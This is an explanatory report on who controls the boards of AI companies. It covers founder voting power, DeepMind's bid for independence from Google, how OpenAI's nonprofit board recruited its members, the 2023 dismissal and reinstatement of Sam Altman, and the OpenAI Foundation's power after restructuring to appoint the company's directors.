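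Both groups that choose the tie-breaking director have money in the company, so an ordinary start-up board has nobody whose job is to represent outsiders. Even the holders of common stock may have little protection. In 2005 the board of Trados, a translation software company, sold it for $60 million. The investors who had appointed most of the directors held preferred shares and received about $52 million, the managers shared nearly $8 million, and the common stockholders got nothing. A Delaware judge ruled in 2013 that the directors had conflicts of interest and had followed an unfair process, but had not broken their duties, because the common stock was already worthless.

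Investors have since lost some of their control over start-up boards. Among start-ups that first raised money in 2003, investors controlled about 60 percent of boards after the second funding round, compared with about 25 percent among those that did so in 2013. More money was available for each company, so founders could bargain harder. Cheaper computing also helped founders. After Amazon began renting out servers in 2006, start-ups in the industries that benefited most needed less cash to start, and investors became less likely to control their boards.

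Training large models costs billions of dollars, yet the founders of AI developers have kept unusually strong control, probably because so many investors wanted to get in. At Anthropic, for example, only one financial investor has had a board seat. HotNews.ro's *Povestea de succes a lui Yasmin Razavi*, a Romanian profile based on reports in the Financial Times and Forbes, explains that Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital became a director as part of a $450 million investment she led in May 2023, when many other funds were avoiding the company. Amazon and Google put in far more money, but neither has had a seat.

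Anthropic's listing in November 2026 seems to have changed who decides whether Razavi keeps her board seat. The founders' votes now decide the three seats that the Trust doesn't fill. The company's draft prospectus named Dario and Daniela Amodei for two of them and left the third open, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Razavi remained a director after the listing, but if she holds that third seat, she will need the founders' votes to keep it.

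### Founders with most of the votes

A company whose founder can elect the entire board may still have a nominating committee, hire search firms and hold an annual meeting, but no candidate can win if the founder objects. The founder can usually also remove directors before their terms end.

In early 2025, Mark Zuckerberg held about 342 million of Meta's ten-vote shares, and nearly 2.2 billion one-vote shares were in circulation. He therefore had around 3.4 billion of 5.6 billion votes, or 61 percent, with less than 14 percent of the stock. Because ten-vote shares lose their extra votes when sold, he could have sold roughly a third of his before falling below half of the votes.

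Early in 2025, Larry Page had about 27 percent of Alphabet's votes and Sergey Brin about 25 percent, so together they could elect every director. If they disagreed, the other shareholders would decide.

Elon Musk's position at SpaceX is stronger than either of these. Before the company merged with xAI in February 2026, he held about 42 percent of the equity and 79 percent of the votes, according to a filing with American communications regulators. If all his shares had carried ten votes and everyone else's one, he would have had 88 percent of the votes, so either some of his shares carried fewer votes or others also held ten-vote stock. The merger and the public share sale in June changed these proportions, but The Straits Times described the listing as concentrating power with Musk.

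Directors who owe their seats to a founder can find it hard to bargain with that founder. In 2016 Facebook (now Meta) wanted to issue non-voting shares so that Zuckerberg could give away most of his stock without losing control. The board asked three independent directors to negotiate with him on behalf of the other shareholders. One of them, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, had passed the stock exchange's test of independence but was a long-standing ally of Zuckerberg. Shareholders sued, and court papers showed that Andreessen had texted Zuckerberg during the negotiations, coaching him on how to win over the other two directors. Facebook dropped the plan in September 2017, just before the trial was due to start.

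Outside shareholders at such companies can raise a problem but can't decide the vote. For years, activists tried to raise child safety and other policy issues at Meta's annual meetings, and the company resisted. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, The Straits Times reported.

Defenders of founder control say it lets a company plan for the long term, ignore impatient investors and refuse a hostile takeover. A founder worried about dangerous AI could also use that control to hold back a product that other shareholders wanted to sell. Anthropic's founders make a similar argument for their 50.1 percent of the general vote, which *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes as part of a design to balance commercial pressure against the company's mission. This protection lasts only as long as the founder's judgement is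 good, and directors have little power to intervene if it fails.

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. Press reports that year said members of the founding team held shares with 100 times the normal votes and had agreed to let Murati vote them. They also said that Murati, the chief executive, had a board vote that counted for one more than all the other directors' votes combined. With four other directors, she would have five votes out of nine, and adding more directors would not let the board outvote her. Delaware law allows this because a company's charter may give some directors more votes than others.

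Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, is a private company and doesn't have to disclose its share classes or directors. It has published very little about either, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone could remove Sutskever.

### DeepMind's attempt to separate from Google

A wholly owned subsidiary has the least control over its board, because its parent holds every vote. DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, tried to get around this after they sold their London laboratory to Google in January 2014. Google had agreed as part of the sale to set up an ethics board to oversee the use of DeepMind's technology. Google never published a list of the board's members, and outsiders saw no sign that it had any influence.

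DeepMind's leaders spent several years negotiating for more independence. According to a Wall Street Journal report in May 2021, they wanted a separate legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought a single corporation should not control the powerful AI they hoped to build. Google ended the talks that year. It gave the job of reviewing ethical questions to a council made up mostly of its own executives.

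DeepMind had little bargaining power. It made heavy losses and had few customers outside Alphabet, which wrote off about £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt in 2019. The founders could have threatened to leave, but Google would have kept the technology and most of the staff. They also had no contractual right to choose directors. They could have insisted on one before the sale, or refused to sell, but afterwards they had to ask the owner to give up control voluntarily, and by 2021 AI was much more valuable to Google than it had been in 2014. Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory in 2023 and put Hassabis in charge of the combined laboratory, so the directors above him are now Alphabet's.

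### How OpenAI's nonprofit board chose its members

OpenAI began as a nonprofit with a self-perpetuating board. Sitting directors could also remove each other, and nobody outside had to approve a choice.

In June 2015, Altman emailed Elon Musk a plan for the AI laboratory that became OpenAI. The email later became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman proposed that five people govern the laboratory: Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and himself. He added that whoever ran it should probably not be on the board. When OpenAI opened that December, Musk and Altman were its co-chairs, and none of the other three had joined.

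OpenAI's first important outside director joined through a grant. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, largely funded, announced $30 million for OpenAI over three years. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined the board as part of the arrangement. Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, through which it hoped to influence OpenAI's approach to safety. It also disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, then researchers at OpenAI, and was engaged to Daniela Amodei. Nine years later, the Amodeis run Anthropic and Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

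Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. OpenAI said he left because of a possible conflict with Tesla's work on AI, but emails it later released show that he had also asked for control of a planned for-profit company and failed to get it. By March 2019, when Altman became chief executive, the board had eight members. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI, and the other five included Karnofsky, Adam D'Angelo, Reid Hoffman and Tasha McCauley, a robotics entrepreneur.

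Most of these outsiders already knew the founders or had given money to OpenAI. Hoffman was one of OpenAI's original donors, and his charitable foundation was one of the first investors in the for-profit arm. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman ran at the time, had put money into D'Angelo's company, Quora. Shivon Zilis, who joined in 2020, had advised OpenAI for years and was an executive at Neuralink, Musk's brain implant company. She had twins with Musk in 2021, while she was on the board, but this did not become public until the following year.

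Karnofsky left in 2021, after the Amodeis had founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, an AI policy specialist who had once worked for him at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that September. Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman and CIA officer, had joined in May. He was the clearest case of a director OpenAI recruited for his experience rather than through a donor or an old friendship. At the start of 2023, the board had nine directors, six of whom did not work at OpenAI.

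Nonprofits everywhere recruit directors through friends and supporters, for sensible reasons. A small charity needs donors, and donors want to see how it spends their money. In 2017, few people both understood advanced AI and worried about its dangers, and many of them knew each other. But a board recruited from its own circle can know a lot about AI safety and little about managing a company with hundreds of employees. With no outside body to break a deadlock, the remaining directors must also agree among themselves to fill a seat, which caused trouble when three directors left in 2023.

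### Chief executives' influence over the choice

Before the exchanges tightened their rules, the chief executive often sat on the nominating committee, and some companies had no such committee. *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members* (Shivdasani and Yermack, 1999) found that companies where the chief executive was involved in this way appointed fewer independent directors than companies where an independent committee chose. They also appointed more "gray" directors, outsiders with conflicts of interest such as a business tie to the company. Their share prices reacted less favourably when they announced a new independent director, so investors apparently doubted that the independence was real. A working-paper version adds that these directors tended to sit on more boards elsewhere, which would leave them less time for each.

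The new rules took most chief executives off nominating committees. Guo and Masulis found that companies that had to adopt fully independent committees became more willing to dismiss chief executives who performed badly. But in data Ferri and colleagues collected years after the change, executives were still the source of at least a fifth of new independent directors.

The Trust can elect most of Anthropic's directors, so Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a controlled company and exempts it from the committee rule. The Standard reports that the company used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on the nominating committee. If the committee agrees on a candidate for one of the three seats the Trust doesn't control, the founders can supply most of the votes.

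Timing provides a rougher measure of influence that anyone can calculate from public information. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, call their version of it co-option:

co-option = directors who joined after the chief executive ÷ all directors

In a sample of large, medium and small listed American companies between 1996 and 2010, on average 47 percent of a board's directors had joined after the chief executive took office. Only 35 percent were independent and had joined before the chief executive.

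When co-option rose by one standard deviation, a typical difference between companies, the link between poor performance and the dismissal of chief executives weakened by about two thirds. Chief executives with co-opted boards received higher pay without more risk, and they spent more on buildings and equipment. The share of directors who were independent by the conventional definition explained little of this once the calculation included co-option.

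Co-option could be a sign of success, since good chief executives stay longer and more directors join during their time in office. Coles and colleagues tested this possibility in two ways. They recalculated co-option after removing the part that time in office could explain, and got similar results. They also looked at companies that the stock exchange rules of the early 2000s had forced to recruit independent directors. The new directors all joined under the current chief executive, so rules meant to strengthen boards also raised co-option. The results mostly held there too. The data on dismissals are crude, though, because companies seldom admit to firing anyone. The study counted every chief executive who left before the age of 60 as dismissed.

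The table applies the formula to OpenAI, which Altman has run since March 2019, and to Anthropic, which Dario Amodei has run from the start. A chief executive counts towards board size but not as a co-opted director.

| Board | There before the chief executive, or from the start | Joined later | Co-option |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI nonprofit, early November 2023 | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley | Toner | 1 ÷ 6 = 0.17 |
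| OpenAI Group, late 2026 | Altman, D'Angelo | Taylor, Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone, Ogunlesi, Seligman, Vélez, Vince | 7 ÷ 9 = 0.78 |
| OpenAI Foundation, late 2026 | Altman, D'Angelo | The same seven, Kolter, Christiano | 9 ÷ 11 = 0.82 |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei | Razavi, Kreps, Hastings | 3 ÷ 5 = 0.60 |
| Anthropic, late 2026 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei | Razavi, Hastings, Liddell, Narasimhan | 4 ÷ 6 = 0.67 |

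The directors not mentioned so far are Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who used to run the Gates Foundation; Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency; the infrastructure investor Adebayo Ogunlesi; Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's top lawyer; and Jay Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent. The late 2026 figures for OpenAI count its directors at the end of 2025 plus the three appointed since, so a departure that OpenAI has not publicised would change them slightly. For Anthropic, the Los Angeles Times' *Netflix chairman Reed Hastings joins board of AI giant Anthropic* (2025) gives the earlier board, and Financial Express gives the later one. Anthropic's figure briefly reached 5 ÷ 7, or 0.71, in between. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026) puts Chris Liddell's arrival in February, and Anthropic still listed Kreps when Vas Narasimhan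 joined in April.

OpenAI's board has changed the most strikingly. The board that dismissed Altman had a co-option of 0.17, far below the average for listed companies, and the present board's is far above it. One dismissal can't confirm a statistical pattern, and Toner, the one co-opted director in 2023, voted to remove him. Still, the other five directors, including Altman, were already on the board when he became chief executive, and only he and D'Angelo are on it today. The present chair, Bret Taylor, did not come from a neutral search either, since the employees who threatened to resign in 2023 unless Altman returned had asked for Taylor by name, as Fan and Nguyen recount.

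The measure is less useful for Anthropic because it errs in both directions. It doesn't count Daniela Amodei as co-opted because she was a director from the start, although nobody would expect her to be impartial about her brother. It counts all four outsiders as co-opted, although the Trust chose three of them. When Hastings joined, the Trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, cited his leadership, his philanthropy and his interest in the problems AI creates for society. If the trustees choose for themselves, a director who joins in 2026 may not owe the seat to Dario Amodei.

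The choice of directors depends partly on who suggests the candidates. Now that Anthropic is listed, a Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires it to disclose who recommended any new outside candidate it asks public shareholders to elect. The rule may not apply to the most important seats, because Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects those directors without a public vote.

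## Vacancies, interim directors and OpenAI's crisis of November 2023

A vacancy changes the number of votes needed for a majority and can lead to ties. A tied motion fails, so a tie preserves the status quo. If six directors split evenly, they can neither dismiss the chief executive nor fill an empty seat. Each side then cares a great deal about who fills the seat, because one new director could give that side a majority. At OpenAI, three vacancies allowed four directors to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, and the fight over his return was largely about who would sit on the next board.

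### Delaware's rules for empty seats

Section 223 of the Delaware Code lets the remaining directors fill an empty seat by majority vote, even when too few remain for an ordinary meeting, unless the charter or bylaws provide otherwise. On a board with nine seats, five directors must normally attend for a valid vote. If five of the nine leave, the other four can't approve a budget, but three of them can choose all five replacements. A sole remaining director could choose the other eight. The same rule covers newly created seats, so a majority that can enlarge the board can also choose who fills the new seats.

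When a class of shares elects certain directors, the remaining directors elected by that class fill any vacancies among them by default. The seat Jay Kreps left on Anthropic's board in 2026 is one of these class seats and belongs to the Trust. Directors who resign effective on a future date may vote on their own successors, so a board that has agreed to resign can still negotiate over who replaces it.

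Stockholders have some protection if a board has few or no directors left. The law firm Fox Rothschild explains that any officer or stockholder can ask the Court of Chancery to order an election when there are no directors. When the directors in office are less than a majority of the whole board, holders of at least 10 percent of the votes can ask for one.

Section 226 lets the court resolve deadlocks by appointing a custodian, an outsider who takes over some or all of the board's powers. In *Kleinberg v. Aharon*, summarised by the law firm Morris James, six directors had split three against three over a business deal and the chief executive's future. The court can appoint a custodian in such a case only if the directors are too divided to reach the required vote, the business is suffering or threatened with irreparable injury, and the stockholders can't end the division themselves. At the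 translation company TransPerfect, the lower court found the owners "hopelessly deadlocked" and appointed a custodian to sell the company, as Seitz wrote for the majority of the Delaware Supreme Court.

These rules also apply to charities, and anyone who asks for a custodian for one must tell Delaware's attorney general within a week. But OpenAI's nonprofit had no stockholders who could call an election. Its directors' failure to agree on new directors would hardly have met the irreparable injury test either, since the business was growing extremely fast.

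### Three departures and no replacements

Three of the nine directors on OpenAI's nonprofit board, all outsiders, left in the first seven months of 2023. Loeber pieced together the dates in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* from archived web pages, tax filings and LinkedIn profiles. Reid Hoffman's profile listed January as his last month, though he announced his departure in March. Shivon Zilis resigned on March 23, and Will Hurd left on July 13 to run for president.

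Hoffman said publicly that he was leaving OpenAI's board voluntarily because he had co-founded Inflection AI, which made a rival chatbot. But Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board* (2023) reported that Altman had insisted that he leave.

OpenAI's six remaining directors were evenly split between employees and outsiders, and three votes were enough to block a candidate. They vetted four people for one seat and could not agree on any of them, according to The New York Times' *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* (2023). The newspaper's sources said the stalemate hardened a divide between Altman and Brockman and the directors opposed to them.

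In October, Altman tried to remove Helen Toner, an outside director, from the board. She had co-written a research paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and he thought it criticised OpenAI's safety work and praised Anthropic's. In an email seen by The New York Times, he complained that the paper was dangerous to OpenAI while the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Toner defended the paper as an academic analysis.

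Removing Toner would have taken four votes. Sutskever later testified that he had at one point supported the idea. Even with his vote and Brockman's, Altman would have needed one of the other outside directors, D'Angelo or McCauley. According to *OpenAI’s Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (2023), a Bloomberg report carried by The Star, Altman told some directors that McCauley had said Toner obviously had to go. McCauley disputed this, and the directors came to see the episode as part of a pattern of manipulation. An OpenAI spokesperson said the account differed significantly from Altman's memory of the conversations.

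Without Toner, three of the five remaining directors would have been OpenAI employees, and those three could have filled every vacancy. The argument over her research paper therefore also concerned control of the board.

### Four votes out of six

OpenAI's bylaws allowed a majority of the directors to remove any director without warning or a formal meeting if they consented in writing. This took five votes on a board of nine and four on a board of six. D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley had three of the four, and Sutskever provided the last.

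Loeber thought the dismissal would have been less likely if even one of the three departed directors had stayed. The vote count only partly supports this, because four votes are also a majority of seven, though a seventh director might have warned Altman or persuaded Sutskever to wait. With two more directors, a majority would have required five votes.

Sutskever testified in May 2026, in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, Reuters reported. In a deposition the previous October, he had said that this did not seem feasible until several directors left in quick succession. He had been waiting for a board whose majority was not "obviously friendly" to Altman. If Semafor's report about Hoffman was right, Altman had helped to create that board.

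At the request of the three outside directors, Sutskever compiled a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against each other. He sent it only to them, as a disappearing email, because he feared that Altman would find a way to end the discussions. Much of the memo rested on screenshots and stories from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Under questioning, Sutskever admitted that he had not checked claims with several of the people it named, and that he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge.

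*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book on OpenAI, reports that the four directors voted to remove Altman on November 16 and told him by video call the next day. They also took Brockman off the board and invited him to keep his job, but he resigned. In their public statement, they said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them.

### What the former directors said under oath

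The directors gave almost no further explanation at the time. Much fuller explanations came out in the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, although each side's lawyers chose which parts the jury heard. Musk argued that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity's mission, so his side had an interest in testimony that made Altman look dishonest. On May 18, 2026, the jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late, and it did not decide whose account of 2023 was right.

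According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*, Toner testified by video that Altman had not given the board "candid and complete information" about safety risks. She said the board hadn't known about GPT-4's release beforehand and later learned that Microsoft had released a version without approval from the Deployment Safety Board. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up this panel to review risky models before release. She said that GPT-4 Turbo came out in November 2023 without the panel's review, and that Altman told the directors it didn't need one. In a podcast interview two years earlier, she had said that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

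McCauley described three concerns about Altman: his resistance to oversight, his lies, and complaints from senior staff. The Mendocino Voice (2026) quoted her as saying, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." She had joined in 2018, "cautiously optimistic" about a nonprofit structure meant to resist investors, but thought the structure depended on managers keeping the board informed.

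Zilis, who had left the board before the dismissal and considered Altman a friend, also had doubts about his candour. She cited a proposal for OpenAI to buy energy from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had a financial interest. Both men disclosed this and did not vote on the deal, but she still thought it was speculative and unlike anything else the board had considered.

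Murati told the court that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026)). When Musk's lawyer asked Altman on cross-examination whether he was completely trustworthy, he answered, "I believe so" (Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*).

The witnesses agree more about Altman's general conduct than about particular events. For example, Toner was definite about GPT-4 Turbo, but Sutskever, whose memo covered the same episode, said in his deposition that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the panel. Several witnesses relied on the same source, because Murati supplied much of Sutskever's evidence and Sutskever's memo went to the outside directors.

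### Staff, investors and Microsoft

The directors had the votes but had not prepared anyone for the decision. Hours after the dismissal, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told them on a video call that they were endangering the company and so violating their duties. Toner replied that even the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission of benefiting humanity. Sutskever remembered the exchange similarly. Toner's answer is a defensible reading of a charity's purpose, but it was a poor way to reassure people whose jobs and shares were at stake.

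Fortune (2023) reported that by Sunday, November 19, investors including Microsoft, Thrive Capital and Tiger Global were working to bring Altman back and reviewing possible new directors, among them Bret Taylor. Microsoft then offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to join them. This made the employees' threat to leave believable, because they could keep working together with computing power and pay from Microsoft. OPB's *How OpenAI's origins explain the Sam Altman drama* (2023) reported that 702 of 770 employees had signed the letter threatening to leave, and other counts range from about 670 to 745. Sutskever also signed, and publicly said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

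Toner later said that a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members*). Sutskever testified that the directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders that weekend about merging the companies and letting Anthropic's team take charge, and that Toner seemed the most supportive. Toner publicly disputed his account but agreed that the call took place. Marketing AI Institute quoted her as saying that she had not brought about the call and that the other directors had not favoured a merger.

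### Bargaining over the next board

The directors could not run OpenAI without its staff, but only they had the legal power to appoint their successors, which gave them their main leverage. They agreed in principle to step down, then refused to resign formally while they vetted candidates (Fortune, 2023).

Altman wanted the directors who had dismissed him to leave the board. He also wanted a statement clearing him of wrongdoing, which they refused. He offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting colleagues' views about Toner, but the directors worried an apology would make that one incident look like the whole reason for his dismissal. The Star's sources said the outgoing directors pressed to keep D'Angelo, partly so that someone on the new board would remember what had happened.

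The clearest evidence about candidates is a text conversation on November 21 between Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella (chief executive), Brad Smith (president) and Kevin Scott (technology chief). A court filing revealed the candidates' names in May 2026, and GeekWire published many of them.

| Candidate | What the texts and testimony show | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor, former co-head of the software company Salesforce | Altman proposed him | Chair from November 2023 |
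| Larry Summers, former US Treasury secretary | Altman was willing to accept him; Smith thought him too unpredictable | Director until November 2025, when he resigned |
| Adam D'Angelo | Altman included him in the proposal | Stayed on the board |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former head of the Gates Foundation | Nadella suggested her | Joined in March 2024 |
| Belinda Johnson, formerly of Airbnb | Scott and Nadella liked the idea | Not appointed |
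| Diane Greene, former head of Google Cloud | Scott and Nadella objected | Not appointed |
| Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director | Scott suggested him; Nadella objected | Not appointed |

Nadella testified that he opposed Greene and Gordon because of their ties to companies that compete with Microsoft in AI. He added that Altman's side had started the discussion and that OpenAI's board could have ignored his views. The board was legally free to do so, since Microsoft had no formal say. But Microsoft was OpenAI's biggest investor, supplied its computing power and had just offered jobs to its entire staff, and none of the people Microsoft rejected joined the board.

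Altman did not get everything he wanted either. When Smith raised concerns about Summers, Altman replied that he would accept Summers to save the company, but complained about the arrangement in strong language. Less is known about which candidates the outgoing directors turned down.

On the evening of November 21, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return under a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board, and Altman accepted an outside investigation. These concessions suggest that the outgoing directors negotiated fairly well from a weak position.

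### What the interim board did

OpenAI called the three directors its "initial" board. When it confirmed them on November 29, it also gave Microsoft an observer's seat (Laird, 2023, *New OpenAI Board Confirmed by Sam Altman with One Big Surprise*). Taylor wrote in the same announcement that he intended to step away once the transition was complete.

Taylor and Summers formed a special committee, which hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. OpenAI said in March 2024 that the firm had interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to Fortune (2024), WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company and had not let Altman respond to their concerns.

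These findings are compatible with both sides' accounts. A board may have good reason to dismiss someone without being obliged to, as in most dismissals of chief executives. The new board still presented the result as a vindication and expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman. Taylor said the dismissal "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", as O'Brien and Hadero reported. Toner's testimony differs, because some of what she accused Altman of hiding was about safety. Both could be right if the board dismissed him for withholding information, whatever it concerned. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders can't check how WilmerHale weighed the evidence.

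On March 8, 2024, the day it released the summary, the board gave Altman back his seat. It also appointed Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery delivery company Instacart. OpenAI promised a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. OpenAI did not add an AI safety researcher to the board until Zico Kolter joined in August 2024.

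Microsoft gave up its observer seat in July 2024, while competition authorities in Europe and the United States were examining its relationship with OpenAI. It said it was now confident in the board's direction and no longer needed the role. Taylor still chaired the board in 2026, long after the tasks he had described as transitional were finished.

### Interim directors elsewhere

Delaware law has no special category for interim directors, who have the same votes and duties as other directors. At an ordinary company, a director who fills a vacancy usually serves until the next election, when stockholders can choose someone else.

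The convenience store chain Cumberland Farms shows what can happen when stockholders fail to elect directors. FindLaw's *Del. Ct. May Appoint Custodian When Shareholder Deadlock Bars Election* recounts that its stockholders deadlocked in 1998, so all nine directors stayed on as "holdovers", who keep their seats until successors are elected. The five outside directors left in 1999, leaving a board of four siblings. Two of them refused to attend the next annual meeting, and the other two asked the court for a custodian. A later Delaware Court of Chancery opinion found that stockholders had by then elected only two directors, while two of the siblings had been holdovers for three years. Temporary directors can stay for a long time when the people who should replace them can't agree, though these stockholders could at least go to court.

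The Bishop Estate is a very wealthy charity that supports the Kamehameha Schools in Hawaii. In 1999 the Internal Revenue Service threatened to end its tax exemption unless its five trustees left. A probate court installed five interim trustees and set up a new process for choosing permanent ones. Two of the interim trustees later won permanent seats through that process, but the interim trustees did not decide when the interim period would end.

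OpenAI's interim directors chose the permanent directors, decided whether the chief executive would rejoin the board, and kept their own seats, all without an election or court approval. When a board chooses its own members, the word "interim" describes only what the directors intend, and nobody outside the board can enforce it.

### Stability or independence

The argument for the interim board is that it stopped OpenAI from collapsing. Nearly all the staff stayed, and the board grew from three people to seven. Nadella, who called the old board's handling of the dismissal "amateur city", thought new directors most needed the maturity to keep OpenAI from blowing up. In his deposition, even Sutskever blamed the rushed process on the old directors' inexperience, and he said he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers. A charity can't pursue its mission through a company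 with no employees, though Toner argued that closing the company could also serve the mission.

The case against the committee's independence is that Altman, with advice from OpenAI's largest investor, negotiated over who would sit on it before it investigated him. Neither Taylor nor Summers worked for him, and both would probably have passed the stock exchanges' independence tests, but those tests don't cover whether the person under investigation had a say in choosing the investigators. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid as an expert witness, told the jury that judging the chief executive is among a nonprofit board's most important jobs, and that the board can't accept incomplete information from one. He assumed that the facts Musk's lawyers gave him were true. If they were, the decision to restore Altman to the board needed a more detailed public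 explanation than it got.

The interim board had two jobs that called for different directors. Saving the company in November 2023 required directors whom Altman, the staff and Microsoft would all accept, and there was no time to find people with no connection to any of them. Judging Altman's conduct required directors who owed him nothing, and by March 2024 the emergency had passed. The interim board could have first appointed new directors, without Altman's or Microsoft's involvement, and let them oversee the review and decide whether he rejoined the board. It could also have published WilmerHale's full findings, with confidential details removed, so that outsiders could check its conclusion without relying on its independence. Instead, it asked the public to trust its judgement of Altman's conduct, the matter on which it was least independent.

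## The OpenAI Foundation's power to appoint the company's directors

The board that dismissed Altman in 2023 governed everything OpenAI did. On October 28, 2025, OpenAI completed a restructuring that moved the business into OpenAI Group, which has its own board. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept its self-perpetuating board. OpenAI had first planned to give the nonprofit no more power than any other minority shareholder, but it dropped that plan in May 2025. The Foundation no longer manages the business. Apart from its approval rights over safety and some large transactions, it controls OpenAI Group only by deciding who sits on the company's board.

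### The special shares

The Foundation has two kinds of shares in OpenAI Group. Its ordinary equity was worth about $130 billion at the closing, or 26 percent of the company. Its power over the company's board comes from a separate class, Class N common stock, which is unrelated to Anthropic's Class N shares. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed the day before the closing, the Foundation's board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors as long as the Foundation holds these shares. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give them up.

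The Foundation can also remove directors, but neither the memorandum nor the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes this power as "sole". According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which cites the company's charter, a two-thirds vote of the shareholders can also remove a director. Shareholders other than the Foundation can remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months. Early coverage, such as Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, described the removal power as the Foundation's alone. Under Delaware's default rule, only the class of shares that elects a director votes on removing that director without cause, so the charter gives investors a power they would not otherwise have.

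The other shareholders would currently find it hard to remove a director whom the Foundation wants to keep. At the closing, Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI Group, and employees, former employees and other investors held 47 percent. If each share carries one vote and removal requires two-thirds of all shares, the holders of about nine tenths of this combined 74 percent would have to vote for removal. Microsoft could defeat the attempt by siding with the Foundation. If the other shareholders succeeded, they could remove three of the nine directors in a year, and the Foundation would choose all three replacements. The Foundation can remove all nine at once by a vote of its board.

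Not For Private Gain still objected to the investors' power, because investors could use it against directors who seem too devoted to the mission. Few directors will face such a vote while the Foundation and Microsoft hold more than half of the shares, but the threat would grow if both holdings shrank.

### What else the restructuring agreements require

California and Delaware attached nearly the same conditions to their decisions not to oppose the restructuring, and several of these conditions concern the board. The California memorandum is a signed contract that ends only if both sides agree in writing, and the San Francisco Superior Court settles disputes about it.

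| Subject | Requirement | Public record in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent majority | Most of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent | Only Altman works for the company, but several others have business ties to it |
| Committees | Audit and risk, compensation, and nominating and governance committees, with only independent members | OpenAI has not published their membership |
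| Foundation-only directors | The chair of the Safety and Security Committee from the start, and one more within a year | Zico Kolter, then Paul Christiano |
| Training | Yearly training for directors who sit on both boards, on their duties to each | OpenAI has not confirmed that it took place |
| Resources | Staff, research and technology from the company, free of charge, as the Foundation reasonably needs | The agreement is not public |
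| Reporting | A public report on progress towards the mission, at least once a year | No report known |

The independence requirement automatically excludes only employees and managers, and OpenAI Group's own board judges everyone else. If it disqualifies none of them, eight of the nine directors are independent. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain counted six Foundation directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, all of whom also sit on the company's board. They are Altman, Taylor, D'Angelo, Vélez, Vince and Adebayo Ogunlesi, whose investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres. If those ties disqualify them, only three of the nine directors are independent, and those three would have to fill every seat on all three committees.

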